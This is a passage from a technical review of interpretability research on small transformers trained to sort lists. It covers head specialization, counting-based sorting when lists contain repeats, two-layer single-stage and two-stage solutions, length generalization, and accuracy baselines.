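The three-head model began by dividing the vocabulary among all three heads, but the third head's share was small, and the other two later took it over. Around step 5,900, the third head's OV diagonal turned negative. Its OV matrix became roughly a negative multiple of the sum of the other two heads' OV matrices, while those heads continued to split the vocabulary between them. The loss on lists with closer numbers fell during this change, but the LLC on the training distribution showed no corresponding change.

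With four heads, one head again became a suppressor while the other three divided the numbers unevenly. After about 87,000 steps, two of the copying heads covered similar ranges. Around step 150,000, one of these expanded to cover the whole vocabulary and took over most of the sorting, while the other two copying heads made only small adjustments. That head's matrices then resembled those of the one-head model.

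Both models were trained on ordinary lists with a mean gap of 4.7, for which two heads learn splitting without suppression. Unusually close or uniform gaps therefore can't explain the suppressing heads here. They fit the idea of a spare head better, since a model that already sorts well with one or two heads needs the rest for little more than small corrections.

### Training without LayerNorm or weight decay

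Urdshals and Urdshals also removed LayerNorm and weight decay from the two-head model, separately and then together. The heads divided the vocabulary to some extent in every case, but the split developed differently.

Without LayerNorm, the model learned much more slowly. Between steps 71 and 348, the circuit rank dropped sharply, and the matrices settled into a smooth, dipole-like pattern. At this stage the model was only 20% accurate and may have been guessing one more than the current number. The pattern began to break up only after about 18,000 steps. The LLC peaked at around step 27,000, then fell as the heads split the vocabulary. The loss leveled off at about step 60,000.

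The early stage of this run shows that rank alone is not enough to judge a solution. The matrices had low rank because they had lost structure the model needed for sorting. The LLC didn't begin to fall until much later, when the model was learning to sort well.

The delay seems to come from using weight decay without LayerNorm. A model with neither passed through a similar dipole-like pattern around step 45 but could already sort by step 391. Urdshals and Urdshals suspect that weight decay pushes the matrices towards simple, low-rank patterns before the model has learned to sort. LayerNorm may protect against this because it restores vectors to a standard size even when weight decay has shrunk the embeddings.

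In the model without either, the heads remained fairly similar. The earlier post measured their overlap at about 0.6, where 1 means their matrices are identical. The split was visible mainly for numbers below about 20.

Removing only weight decay had little effect on how fast the model learned, and by step 133 it could sort. Its heads then specialized between steps 1,985 and 10,066, while the LLC fell and the circuit rank stayed constant. The division between heads was again clearest below 20. The model's loss was the lowest in the study, and it was also low on lists with closer numbers, at about 0.01.

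Urdshals and Urdshals think this result supports the idea that neural networks drift towards simpler solutions without outside pressure. Weight decay can't have caused the fall in the LLC in this run, but other parts of the training could still favor simplicity. Urdshals and Urdshals pointed out in the earlier post that Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, has some regularizing effect of its own. Repeating the run with a different optimizer would test how much of the split depends on Adam.

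## When do trained sorters use a different method?

The list [8, 3, 9, 8] should be sorted as 3, 8, 8, 9, so the model should write 8 after the first 8 and 9 after the second. A model that uses only the current number and the unsorted list must write the same number both times, because neither input has changed. If it attends to the smallest number strictly larger than the current one, it writes 9 after the first 8 and leaves out the second 8. If it attends to the smallest number greater than or equal to the current one, it keeps writing 8 until the output is full.

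The models that follow the attention rule most clearly, including those of Bagiński and Kolly, all learned from lists without repeats. Qi and Zhong also trained models on lists with repeats, and found that those models used a different method.

Qi and Zhong first considered how position could fix the attention rule. The model should repeat the current number unless the list contains as many larger numbers as there are places left to fill. After the first 8, two places are left and only one number is larger, so the model should write 8 again. After the second 8, one place is left for one larger number, so it should write 9. They also expressed this rule as a score for each possible output. An output above the current number scores the count of list numbers at least as large as that output, and any other output scores the number of places left. Ties go to the larger output. Attention could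 compute these counts in principle, but the trained models didn't seem to be learning to do so.

### Finding the k-th number by counting

Qi and Zhong's bidirectional model, which has no causal mask, takes lists of up to ten numbers and outputs all the sorted numbers at once, so it has no current number to start from. The token at each position comes from the shuffled list and gives almost no help in finding the number that belongs there after sorting.

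The model has to find the $k$-th number of the sorted list directly, counting from 0. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, Qi and Zhong define a score for every possible output $x$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k+0.5)\,x$$

Each term in the sum is 0 until $x$ passes $a_i$, and then falls by 1 for every further step. The slope of the whole function is therefore

$$k + 0.5 - (\text{number of list elements below } x).$$

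As long as $x$ is no larger than the right answer, at most $k$ elements lie below it, so the slope is at least 0.5 and the score rises. Beyond the right answer, at least $k+1$ elements lie below $x$, so the slope is at most −0.5 and the score falls. The score therefore peaks at the $k$-th element. Without the extra 0.5, the slope could be 0 between two neighboring elements, and their scores would tie.

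In Qi and Zhong's example the list is [3, 10] and $k = 1$, so the answer should be 10:

| $x$ | $\min(0, 3-x)$ | $\min(0, 10-x)$ | $1.5x$ | $f_1(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | −6 | 0 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | −7 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| 11 | −8 | −1 | 16.5 | 7.5 |

The slope is 1.5 up to 3, then 0.5 up to 10, then −0.5. For $k=0$ every slope is lower by 1, so the score starts to fall at 3 instead of 10.

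Repeated numbers need no special treatment here. In [8, 3, 9, 8], the slope drops by 2 at the value 8 because 8 appears twice. It goes from 0.5 to −1.5 for $k=1$ and from 1.5 to −0.5 for $k=2$, so the peak is at 8 in both cases and both places get an 8. For $k=3$, the slope is still 0.5 between 8 and 9, so the peak moves to 9.

People who write sorting programs for transformers by hand also count, but differently. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. One of its programs counts how many list elements are smaller than each number. That count is the number's place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves the number there. Two 8s would get the same place, so the program needs a tie-break, such as adding a small multiple of each number's position before comparing. The learned method avoids this problem because it doesn't assign each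 8 to a particular place.

### The count in the weights

A single attention head can compute $f_k$. Suppose that it gives every number in the list the same attention weight $w$, and the start token (the fixed token before the list) a weight $b$. Suppose also that attending to a number $a_i$ adds $\min(0, a_i - x)$ to the logit of output $x$, and that attending to the start token adds $sx$, a line with slope $s$. The logits are then

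$$w\left[\sum_i \min(0, a_i - x) + \frac{b\,s}{w}\,x\right].$$

The factor $w$ outside the brackets doesn't change which output is highest. The expression inside equals $f_k(x)$ if $b/w = (k+0.5)/s$, so the ratio of attention on the start token to attention on a number has to grow linearly with the position.

Qi and Zhong found each of these ingredients in the trained model. At nearly every position, the head attended almost equally to the numbers 0 to 8, regardless of the token at that position. Each copy of a repeated number gets its own share of attention, so three 5s count three times. The ratio $b/w$ rose roughly linearly.

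The OV rows of the numbers are tent-shaped and peak at the attended number, with about the same slopes in every row. The function $\min(0, a_i - x)$ is flat to the left of $a_i$, but adding a line makes it a tent. For instance, $\min(0, a_i - x) + x/2$ rises by half a unit per value up to $a_i$ and falls by half a unit per value after it. If every row includes the same line, including the start token's row, the line's contribution doesn't depend on how the head divides its attention, just like the shared contribution of the position embeddings. The direct path to the output can then cancel it. Nobody has checked whether the direct path does this in the trained model.

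When the tents slope equally on both sides, their sum is highest at the median of the list. The start token's rising line tilts this sum, moving the peak further towards the larger numbers as the token gets more attention.

The equal attention has two exceptions. One is the number 9, which generally gets less attention than the others. Qi and Zhong point out that no output is larger than 9, so $\min(0, 9-x)$ is always 0 and 9 adds nothing to the sum. Another explanation they offer is that the rows of 9 and the start token are both rising lines, so the model can partly substitute one for the other. The other exception is the first place in the sorted list, where the head attends more to smaller numbers. For that output it seems to find the minimum, much as the causal models do at the separator.

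Counting requires much larger differences between the entries in a row than attending to one number does. When ten numbers share the attention, each gets at most a tenth of it. The right answer can lead the next value by as little as half a unit of $f_k$, so a 99 to 1 preference for the right answer over that value requires $0.5 \times \text{slope} / 10 \ge 4.6$. Each row therefore has to fall by at least 92 per value, while a diagonal entry of about 5 would be enough if one number received all the attention.

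### How well each model handles repeats

Qi and Zhong first trained their causal model on uniformly random lists of ten digits, with repeats allowed. The model did badly on lists with many copies of a few close numbers, such as five 0s and five 1s, and often wrote 0 for 1 or 1 for 0 near the middle of the output. They therefore built harder training lists. For two-thirds of them, they picked a random subset of the ten values and drew the list from that, and for the rest they drew from a run of consecutive values.

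They tested the models on 4,000 uniformly random lists and 4,000 of these hard ones:

| Model | Average loss | Random lists | Hard lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.015 | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Causal, clipped loss | – | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bidirectional | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |

The order surprised the researchers because the causal model has the easier task. Its lists always have the same length, and it has access to the numbers it has already written.

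Qi and Zhong tested the bidirectional model on another million hard lists to look for failures, and it got two wrong. It sorted one 0 and seven 9s as 0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9. Given two 8s and eight 9s, it wrote only one 8. Both errors are in the second place, where the start token should contribute a slope of 1.5. In the first list, the total slope between 0 and 9 is only 0.5, so a start-token contribution one-third too small would flatten it, and small irregularities in the rows could then determine the output. In the second list, the slope between 8 and 9 is −0.5, and a contribution one-third too large would flatten it. Both lists also consist mostly of 9s, the number the head treats differently. Qi and Zhong think more training lists with exactly two distinct numbers would probably remove these errors.

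The wrong 5 did no further damage, because this model calculates each place separately.

The causal model's errors also occurred where the output should switch from one number to the next. Given five 1s and five 9s, it wrote an 8 in place of the first 9, although 9 also had a high logit. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote a seventh 8.

Its QK matrix mixes the two methods. When the current and attended numbers are both between 0 and 4, the attention is fairly even, as counting requires. When both are between 5 and 9, parts of the matrix are upper-triangular, as under the attention rule. Qi and Zhong think, but aren't certain, that the model combines counting with the position-based repair. This seems to conflict with their remark that the models weren't heading towards that repair.

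### Does the easier rule get in the way?

Qi and Zhong hypothesize that the causal model starts with the attention rule because it is easier to begin learning, and then has trouble switching to another method. The rule is hard to get exactly right when the list contains repeated numbers. The bidirectional model has no current number to compare with the list, so it can only sort by counting.

The first of two pieces of evidence for this hypothesis is how the causal model's QK matrix changes during training. The triangular pattern appears early, and the matrix later shifts somewhat towards even attention in the rows for small numbers, but little in the others. The hypothesis predicts this order, but a single run can't show that the early pattern made the later shift difficult.

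The other is an experiment in which Qi and Zhong made the causal model use the same query vector whatever the current number was, so that the number could no longer affect where the head attended. The loss fell to about 0.0003 and the accuracy rose to 100%. The OV rows had much the same shape as in the bidirectional model, so this model was apparently counting too. In their code the query is also the same at every position, so the attention scores can't change as the output grows. The tilt that picks out the $k$-th number must then come from elsewhere, most simply from the position embedding's direct path to the logits. This can work because the list length is fixed.

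This result is strong evidence that the ordinary causal model's errors come from training rather than from what the model can represent. The ordinary model could copy the restricted one exactly by setting $W_Q$ to zero and supplying the fixed query through the constant term that Qi and Zhong's models add to the query. Training therefore failed to find a solution with a fiftieth of the loss, even though the model could represent it.

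It is weaker evidence that the attention rule interfered with counting, because fixing the query does more than rule out that rule. It also removes thousands of adjustable weights and prevents the head from using the current number in any other way. A more direct test would hold the query fixed for the first few thousand batches and then let it train. If the model kept counting, early training would determine the method. If it drifted back to a mixture of methods, training would favor the mixture regardless of which method the model learned first.

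The model's size also matters. With vectors 300 numbers long instead of 56, the causal model reached about 99.9% accuracy without any change to its query. Qi and Zhong found no more errors after they also clipped the loss at 0.02 for each prediction, which removes the reward for improving predictions that are already good. They don't know whether clipping would help in general or they were lucky. But the wider model largely overcame the problem even without clipping, so the early rule doesn't always trap a model. They report only one result for each setup, so it's unclear how much the results vary between runs.

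Other work supports the idea that one task can have several learnable solutions and that details of the setup determine which one a network learns. Gatmiry and colleagues found that their two-layer sorters, trained without repeats, learn one of two methods depending on the initial weights. They also cite earlier work on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), where changes to the architecture can determine which of two algorithms a network learns.

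### Agents that sort by swapping neighbors

A transformer can also sort a list by swapping neighboring numbers, as the textbook method bubble sort does, instead of writing out a sorted list. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers to sort this way. Each transformer received a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 and repeatedly picked two neighbors to swap until the list was in order or it had made 1,000 swaps. They were trained by reinforcement learning, which gives rewards for results instead of correct answers to imitate. A swap that completed the sorting earned 1 point, and every other swap lost 0.001 points.

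The models have one attention head and a causal mask, so only the last position can attend to the whole list. In most of the successful agents, the attention scores at that position roughly follow the size of the numbers. The agent then tends to swap the two neighbors whose scores differ most. As an invented example, suppose the scores equal the numbers. In [2, 6, 1, 4, 3, 5] the largest drop is from 6 to 1, so the agent swaps them and gets [2, 1, 6, 4, 3, 5]. Swapping two neighbors that are in the wrong order always leaves one fewer pair out of order, so the agent can't return to an earlier order.

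Here a single row of attention scores ranks the whole list, and the output depends on the differences between the scores. A sorter that writes out the list instead uses its scores to pick one number to copy.

But the ranking is far from perfect. With embeddings of about 30 numbers or more, 87% of the pairs in a list of six had their scores in the right order, so about two of the 15 pairs were reversed. For lists of eight, the figure was 78% among the accurate agents, compared with 50% by chance. The agent chose the swap with the largest difference about 76% of the time for lists of six and 77% for lists of eight, and it chose one of the two swaps with the largest differences more than 90% of the time.

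The agents also don't seem to need the ranking. For lists of six, accuracy was already close to 100% with embeddings only about 6 numbers long, while the ranking kept improving until they were about 30 numbers long. With the shortest embeddings, even accurate agents had rankings close to chance. They must have chosen their swaps in some other way, which Bhalla and colleagues don't identify. The study also measures only how well scores and choices agree. Changing the scores and recording whether the swaps change to match would show how much the agents rely on the scores.

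Longer lists were also much harder to learn. Among agents with embeddings longer than 16, 99.2% of those sorting six numbers chose a correct swap for every possible list, compared with only 37.4% of those sorting eight.

### Sorting as a matching problem

Sorting can also mean matching each number $x_i$ to a place $y_j$, with one number per place, so that the sum of the squared differences $(x_i - y_j)^2$ is as small as possible. For the numbers 5 and 2 and the places 1 and 2, the sorted order gives $(2-1)^2 + (5-2)^2 = 10$ and the other order gives 16. Swapping two numbers that are in the wrong order always lowers the sum, so the matching with the lowest sum is the sorted list. Matching problems of this kind are called *optimal transport*.

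Daneshmand (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport*, proved that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention can solve them approximately, and so approximately sort lists of any length without a change to its weights. The proof replaces the strict matching with a table of positive shares $P_{ij}$, in which every row and every column has the same total. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the shares spread out, and the best table then has the form

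$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-(x_i-y_j)^2 + u_i + v_j}{\lambda} - 1\right).$$

The shares are exponentials of scores, which softmax also computes. The unknowns are a correction $u_i$ for each number and a correction $v_j$ for each place. If the shares for a number add up to too much, its $u_i$ must decrease, and likewise for a place and its $v_j$. One layer with two heads can make one round of corrections, with one head updating $u$ and the other $v$. Further layers repeat the step. The input needs extra columns to store the corrections between layers.

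Daneshmand (2024) tested this on a transformer with hand-set weights and 2,000 layers in *Provable optimal transport with transformers*, an earlier version of the work. The transformer turned the input [0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.0] into [0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73], and the same weights also approximately sorted eight numbers.

The proof guarantees much less than this. According to Daneshmand's summary of the 2026 result, the error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{n}\,e^{1/\lambda}/\sqrt{\ell}$ for $n$ numbers and $\ell$ layers, so halving the bound takes four times as many layers. The 2024 experiments used $\lambda = 0.005$, which makes $e^{1/\lambda}$ about $10^{87}$, so the bound is too loose to be informative for any network that anyone could build.

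The construction shows that softmax attention can sort this way, but not that training leads to this method. Daneshmand trained a 20-layer model on seven points, and its attention moved closer to the best matching across layers, including on inputs with eight and nine points. In the 2024 version, however, every training list was a shuffling of $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. The correct output therefore always matched the position values already in the input, and a model could have reached a low loss by copying them. The 2026 version used randomly generated training points, and the model still found good approximations for nine points.

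Those models also have an advantage over the list-writing sorters because they receive the numbers as quantities instead of arbitrary tokens. Both versions also rely on the extra input columns, and the 2024 model did much worse without them. Daneshmand leaves open whether the hand-set weights are even a minimum of the training loss.

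## What changes when the model has a second layer?

One attention layer is enough to sort a list without repeats. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with two attention layers and studied what the extra layer learned.

The models also have an MLP in each layer, so their QK and OV matrices leave out part of the computation.

In the main setup, the models trained on lists of 16 numbers from 256, with 4,096 new lists at each of 60,000 steps, or about 246 million lists in total. There are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose 16 numbers from 256, so the same set would almost never appear twice. The models reached 100% accuracy early, and training continued until the loss was close to zero.

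### Two solutions from the same training data

The researchers switched off one attention layer at a time in the trained models and left the MLPs in place. No model could sort without the first attention layer. When the second was off, some models still sorted every list, while the rest sorted almost none. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model *single-stage* if it can sort without the second attention layer, and *two-stage* if it can't. Every run used the same training lists in the same order, so the difference came from the random initial weights.

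Without their second attention layer, two-stage models sort almost no lists, but they still get some predictions right, mainly where the next number is close to the current one. A list counts as sorted only if all 16 predictions are right, so a model with 70% of its predictions right would sort just 0.3% of lists.

### A shortlist instead of a single number

Single-stage models follow the same rule as the one-layer sorters, but less sharply. In lists of 16, about 3.6 tokens on average each get more than 4% of the first head's attention. Gatmiry and colleagues use the term *candidate set* for the numbers that get a substantial share. The second head almost never attends to the number that the model predicts next.

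They hypothesize that the MLPs and the unembedding choose among these candidates. Removing the second attention layer shows that the choice doesn't happen in that layer, but it doesn't show where the choice does happen.

Another sorting model has an MLP that does something similar. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained transformers as short programs, deleting every line that didn't affect the predictions. They accepted a program only if it matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. In their sorting program, an attention step favors numbers slightly above the current one, and a second step processes the resulting mixture. They tested the second step on twelve sample mixtures. It picked a number if that number's share was clearly larger than the others. If the shares were nearly even,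 as they are when no larger number remains, it produced the token that ends the output.

This supports only half of the hypothesis. The step in the program picks the number with the largest share of attention, but single-stage models can also output the right number when a larger one gets more attention. To do that, their MLPs would have to correct the ranking as well as sharpen it.

### Why consecutive integers are hard

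Single-stage models can't sort a shuffled list of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116, but two-stage models can. About 63% of the training lists contain at least one isolated gap of 1, and the models sort those lists correctly, so isolated gaps of 1 can't explain the failure.

The training lists rarely contain tightly clustered numbers. The chance that the next two gaps are both 1 is 0.37%, and for the next three it is 0.02%. Only 241 of the $10^{25}$ possible sets are fully consecutive.

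Crowding matters because the first layer can't adjust its scores to the list. Without position embeddings, the score between two numbers is the same in every list, so a denser list puts more numbers in the high-scoring part of the row. As an invented example, suppose that every excluded token gets a negligible share and that the scores of larger numbers fall by 0.07 per value. With evenly spaced numbers and many of them still to come, the attention would be:

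| List | Gap | Share of the next number | Numbers above 4% | Measured in single-stage models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from 256 | 15.1 | 65% | 3 | 3.6 |
| 128 from 256 | 2.0 | 13% | 9 | 8.7 |
| all 256 | 1 | 7% | 8 | – |

The match with the measurements shows that the candidate set can grow this much without any change in the scores. It doesn't show that the trained scores fall in a straight line, because I chose the slope to fit. On consecutive integers, the next number would get 6.8% of the attention and the one after it 6.3%, so the MLPs would have very little information for telling which comes next.

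### How the two layers divide the work

In two-stage models, both heads are more selective. In lists of 16, the average number of tokens that each get more than 4% of a head's attention is only about 1.5. At average gaps, the first head picks out the right number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%.

The first head contributes mostly when the gap is small. As the gap grows, its attention moves from the unsorted half to the separator and the sorted half, neither of which can contain the next number. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most, but not all, two-stage models still made every prediction correctly at a gap of 1, so the two layers divide the work differently in different models.

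They also tested each head's influence by forcing it to attend to a chosen wrong number and counting how often the model then predicted that number. For the first head, they changed only the path that bypasses the second attention layer, so that layer still received its normal input. They ran this test on 23 two-stage models, using lists of 32 numbers drawn from 512 possible values.

Redirecting the second head changed the prediction to the chosen number nearly 100% of the time, whatever the gap. The effect of redirecting the first head varied widely between models at a gap of 1 and almost disappeared by a gap of 20. For about 20% of inputs at a gap of 1, each intervention worked on its own, so both heads can influence the output there. Because these interventions force the model's attention, they show what each head can do to the output, which may be more than it does on an ordinary list.

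The first layer's accuracy depends on the size of the current number as well as the gap, so dividing the work between the layers by gap alone is too simple. In a further test without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was close to chance for small current numbers, rose steeply around 150 and was almost perfect above about 250. At a gap of 10 it leveled off at about 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero for all current numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain why the first layer does better with large numbers.

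### The first layer's hint

At intermediate gaps, Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer helps the second by giving it an upper bound on the next-larger number. Take the list [7, 5, 12, 3] with 5 as the current number. If the first head attends to 12, the next-larger number can't be above 12, because 12 is in the list and larger than 5. The second head only needs to search between 5 and 12. Any number in the list above the current one gives a valid bound, so the first head can be useful even when it attends to the wrong number.

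To look for this in the weights, the researchers considered the simple case in which the first head attends to only one token from each position. The second head's score then depends on four numbers:

$$s(z,x,t,y) = q(z,x)\cdot k(t,y)$$

Here $z$ is the current number, and $x$ is the number that the first head attends to from $z$'s position. The second head is scoring the candidate $t$, and $y$ is the number that the first head attends to from $t$'s position.

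Heatmaps for $z=250$ showed that $y$ made almost no difference, which makes sense because a token in the unsorted half can only attend to the tokens before it, so its $y$ depends on how the list was shuffled. Changing $x$ had a strong effect. A band of high scores appeared for candidates between $z$ and $x$, as the upper-bound account predicts.

The formula assumes that the second head uses only the output of the first MLP. The researchers tested this by removing everything else from the second head's input. In 13 of 15 two-stage models, the share of lists sorted correctly fell by at most 0.05 percentage points. The other two, both with a vocabulary of 1,024 numbers, also used other parts of the residual stream.

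Next, Gatmiry and colleagues set $z$ to 250, varied $x$, and recorded which number in the whole vocabulary the second head scored highest, averaging over 23 models. This number usually lay between 250 and $x$ and rose with $x$, but the pattern broke down when $x$ was only slightly above 250. For large $x$, the number leveled off near 300. They suggest that this happens because values of $x$ so far above $z$ are rare in training.

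The model can still jump from 250 to a number well above 300 despite the leveling-off, because the second head only compares tokens that are in its context. If the next number is 350, it only has to score higher than the other tokens there, even though 300 would have scored higher had it been in the list. With 32 numbers drawn from 512, about 3% of gaps are wider than 50.

The first head often divides its attention. When the researchers split it equally between two, three or four numbers, the second head's preference followed the smallest of them, not their average. The right answer is the smallest number above the current one, so the first layer may be passing on something more specific than an upper bound. The second head would then filter out the larger candidates rather than search an interval.

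Gatmiry and colleagues also hypothesize that the second head is more accurate because its search is narrower. This is consistent with its scores being smoother within the interval than the first head's are across the vocabulary. But the experiments with $x$ recorded how the second head scored numbers, not the model's output. To measure how much the model depends on the hint, one could give the second head a misleading one on real lists, such as a number below the right answer, and count the resulting errors.

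An earlier two-layer sorter with MLPs ended its computation in a similar way. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, compared the residual stream at each stage with the vectors for individual numbers. For the list [5, 17, 43, 78, 92] with 43 as the current number, the stream after the second attention layer strongly matched the vectors for both 43 and 78. The last MLP then removed most or all of the 43 component. An MLP could therefore do after attention what the filter does in an attention-only sorter. This evidence is observational and involved no interventions on the model.

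### Sorting lists longer than those in training

Two-layer models trained on lists of 16 numbers could sort lists of any length up to all 256 numbers almost perfectly. One-layer models failed on long lists.

Researchers had known for years that sorting transformers struggle with lists longer than those they were trained on. Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, trained transformers on lists of up to eight numbers, and accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. They found that the standard model confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and that its attention became less focused on these longer lists. They added a learned mask that hid the numbers already in the output, so the model only had to find the smallest one left. With the mask, the model sorted lists of 100 without error.

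Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems. Close numbers are uncommon at the training length but become common as the list grows, and the first head of a two-stage model contributes most when gaps are small. At a length of 128, about 3.1 tokens each receive more than 4% of that head's attention, compared with 8.7 in single-stage models. In the invented example above, the fall per value would have to be at least 0.5 instead of 0.07 to keep the number of such tokens to three. The second head's candidate set grows faster and reaches about six tokens at a length of 256.

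Having more tokens is a smaller problem than having numbers closer together. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows, but a list of distinct numbers chosen from 256 can't grow forever. To get 99% of the attention, a token's score must exceed all the others by 8.1 in a sequence of 33 tokens and by 10.8 in one of 513. This is a modest increase, while the average distance to the closest competing number shrinks by a factor of 15.

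Sharper attention can't help if the scores are in the wrong order. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, demonstrated this on the related task of picking the highest-priority item from a set. Networks trained on at most 16 items had scoring errors of a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors hardly matter among 16 items, but with 4,096 items, picking the highest-scoring one was right only 36.3% of the time.

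Without extra help, Awasthi and Gupta's two-layer model sorted almost no lists of 100 numbers, and unfocused attention was at least part of the reason. Multiplying the attention scores by a learned factor that grows with the logarithm of the list length raised the share it sorted correctly to 45.2%. Training the model to name the next number after a given one, alongside sorting, raised it to 52.4%. Their training differed from Gatmiry and colleagues' in ways that make long lists harder. Numbers could repeat, and 80% of the lists had only two to five numbers, so numbers close in value were rare.

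The length of the training lists also mattered for Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage models. All the models trained on lists of 16 or more could sort the longest lists, but none trained on shorter lists did so perfectly. Among models trained on lists of four, those whose first head kept more attention on the unsorted half at a gap of 1 did better on long lists (correlation 0.77). This correlation supports the explanation based on small gaps, but it doesn't show that the head's behavior caused the difference.

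Longer training lists help single-stage models with close numbers. After training on lists of 32, they got 89% of the predictions right within a fully consecutive list. If errors were independent, they would get all 31 predictions right, and so sort the list correctly, only about 3% of the time. After training on lists of 64, they made no errors on consecutive numbers. But longer training lists also contain fewer wide gaps. Every model handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, and this limit fell as the training lists got longer. Two-stage models typically had a higher limit than single-stage models.

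One-layer models with one head could not sort long lists, but adding either a second head or a second layer can fix this. With two heads per layer and embeddings 64 numbers long, every two-layer model was single-stage, yet all of them could sort long lists. One-layer models with two heads could too. In a separate set of 20 one-layer models with two heads, the models lost most of their accuracy when either head was removed. The paper doesn't examine how the two heads work together, but they might divide the vocabulary as the heads in McDougall's model do.

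A second layer doesn't always help with longer inputs either. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find only the smallest number in a list, which is the first step of sorting. The numbers could repeat and came from a much larger range, 1 to 4,096. Models that didn't need the second attention layer did better on long lists than two-stage models, because the two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum.

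### What determines which solution a model learns

The size of the initial weights can affect which of the two solutions a model learns. In an experiment with 100 models per setting, trained on lists of 16 numbers drawn from a set of 128, 26% of the models became two-stage when both layers had an initial scale of 0.01. All of them became two-stage when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012 instead.

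This is an intervention on training, so it shows that the relative scale affects which solution emerges. The reason is less certain, but Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights gets larger updates at first and develops structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes involved, the second has little left to learn. Tracking both heads through the early steps of training would test this explanation.

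Steering doesn't guarantee that a model can sort long lists. Some models with the larger second-layer scale counted as two-stage but did worse on long lists. The worst one appeared to rely more on its second layer and to divide the work by gap less clearly than the best one.

The absolute scale of the initial weights also matters. About half of the models became two-stage when both layers started with very small weights, and almost none did when both started with very large weights. Between these extremes, the share of two-stage models rose and fell unpredictably. Vocabulary size had a clearer effect. Nearly all models were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64 numbers, while most were two-stage with 512.

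None of 50 four-layer models with equal initial scales across layers could sort using only the first attention layer. Halving the initial scale of the other three layers produced 14 models that could. These 14 failed on long lists, while all the models that needed at least two attention layers could sort them.

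## How much of the model's accuracy does the account explain?

"The model attends to the next number and copies it" combines three claims, and a sorter can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

According to the attention claim, the head gives its largest weight to the next-larger number. Attention weights from many lists are enough to test this. The claim can fail even in a model that sorts well. In close triples, and in some predictions of the single-stage models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained, the model outputs the right number even though it attends most to a wrong one.

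The output claim is that attention and copying together give the right number the highest score. One can test this on real lists by adding up the OV rows, weighted by the attention, and checking whether the next number has the largest total.

The completeness claim is that the rest of the model, including the position embeddings and the direct path, doesn't matter. Plots of the QK and OV matrices can't support it because they leave those parts out. Supporting it requires removing each part, or replacing it with an average, and counting the new errors.

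High accuracy alone establishes none of the three, since a model that sorts by counting can be just as accurate.

### How well can a model do without the list?

The natural baseline is a model that predicts without access to the unsorted half. Suppose such a model receives only the current number $c$ in McDougall's design, which uses ten numbers from 0 to 50. The number of sets that contain $c$ and $c+d$ but nothing in between is $\binom{50-d}{8}$. This falls as $d$ grows, so the best guess is always $c+1$.

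Guessing that the next number is one more than the current number is right whenever the gap is 1, which happens 10/51 of the time, or about 19.6%, averaged over current numbers. The guess is right 18% of the time after 20, 28% after 45, and always after 49. At the separator, the best guess is 0, which is also right in 10 of 51 cases. A model that always made these guesses would get all ten predictions right only for the list 0 to 9, which is one set in 12.8 billion.

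Position embeddings don't raise this accuracy. If $r$ numbers are still to come, the chance that the next one is $o$ is

$$P(o \mid c, r) = \binom{50-o}{r-1}\Big/\binom{50-c}{r} \qquad \text{for } o > c.$$

This never increases with $o$, so $c+1$ is still the best guess, or ties for best when only one number remains. Position still helps the model estimate how likely the guess is, which lowers the loss. If every prediction follows this formula, the ten probabilities multiply to 1 in 12.8 billion, the chance of drawing that particular set. The ten losses therefore add up to $\ln(12.8 \times 10^9) \approx 23.3$, an average of 2.33 per prediction. No model can do better on average without access to the list.

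A model with no attention layer could get as close to 2.33 as its weights allow. The logarithm of the formula is the sum of two terms, one that depends on the position and the output, and one that rules out every number up to $c$. The position embedding can supply the first term and the current number's embedding the second, because their contributions to the logits add.

The 19.6% limit is specific to McDougall's design. For $k$ numbers drawn from $n$, the limit is $k/n$, so an accuracy that is impressive in one setting can be trivial in another. This matters when comparing the models of Bagiński and Kolly, who varied both list length and vocabulary size.

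The attention rule filters out numbers that are not larger than the current one and ranks the rest to select the smallest. Without the filter, a head would always select the smallest number in the list, which is correct for one output in ten. If it filtered but did not rank, it would have to choose at random among the $r$ larger numbers and would be correct $1/r$ of the time.

| What determines the prediction | Accuracy per prediction | Average loss |
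|---|---|---|
| Ranking without the filter | 10% | – |
| Current number and place, without the list | 19.6% | 2.33 |
| Filter without the ranking | 29.3% | 1.51 |
| Filter and ranking, perfectly sharp | 100% | 0 |

For comparison, the regional losses that Urdshals and Urdshals report for their two-head model, which exclude the first output, average 0.037 when weighted by how often each region occurs. So access to the list removes about 98% of the loss that a model without that access can't avoid. This figure covers everything the attention layer does, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the next-number rule.

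### One model that sorted every possible set

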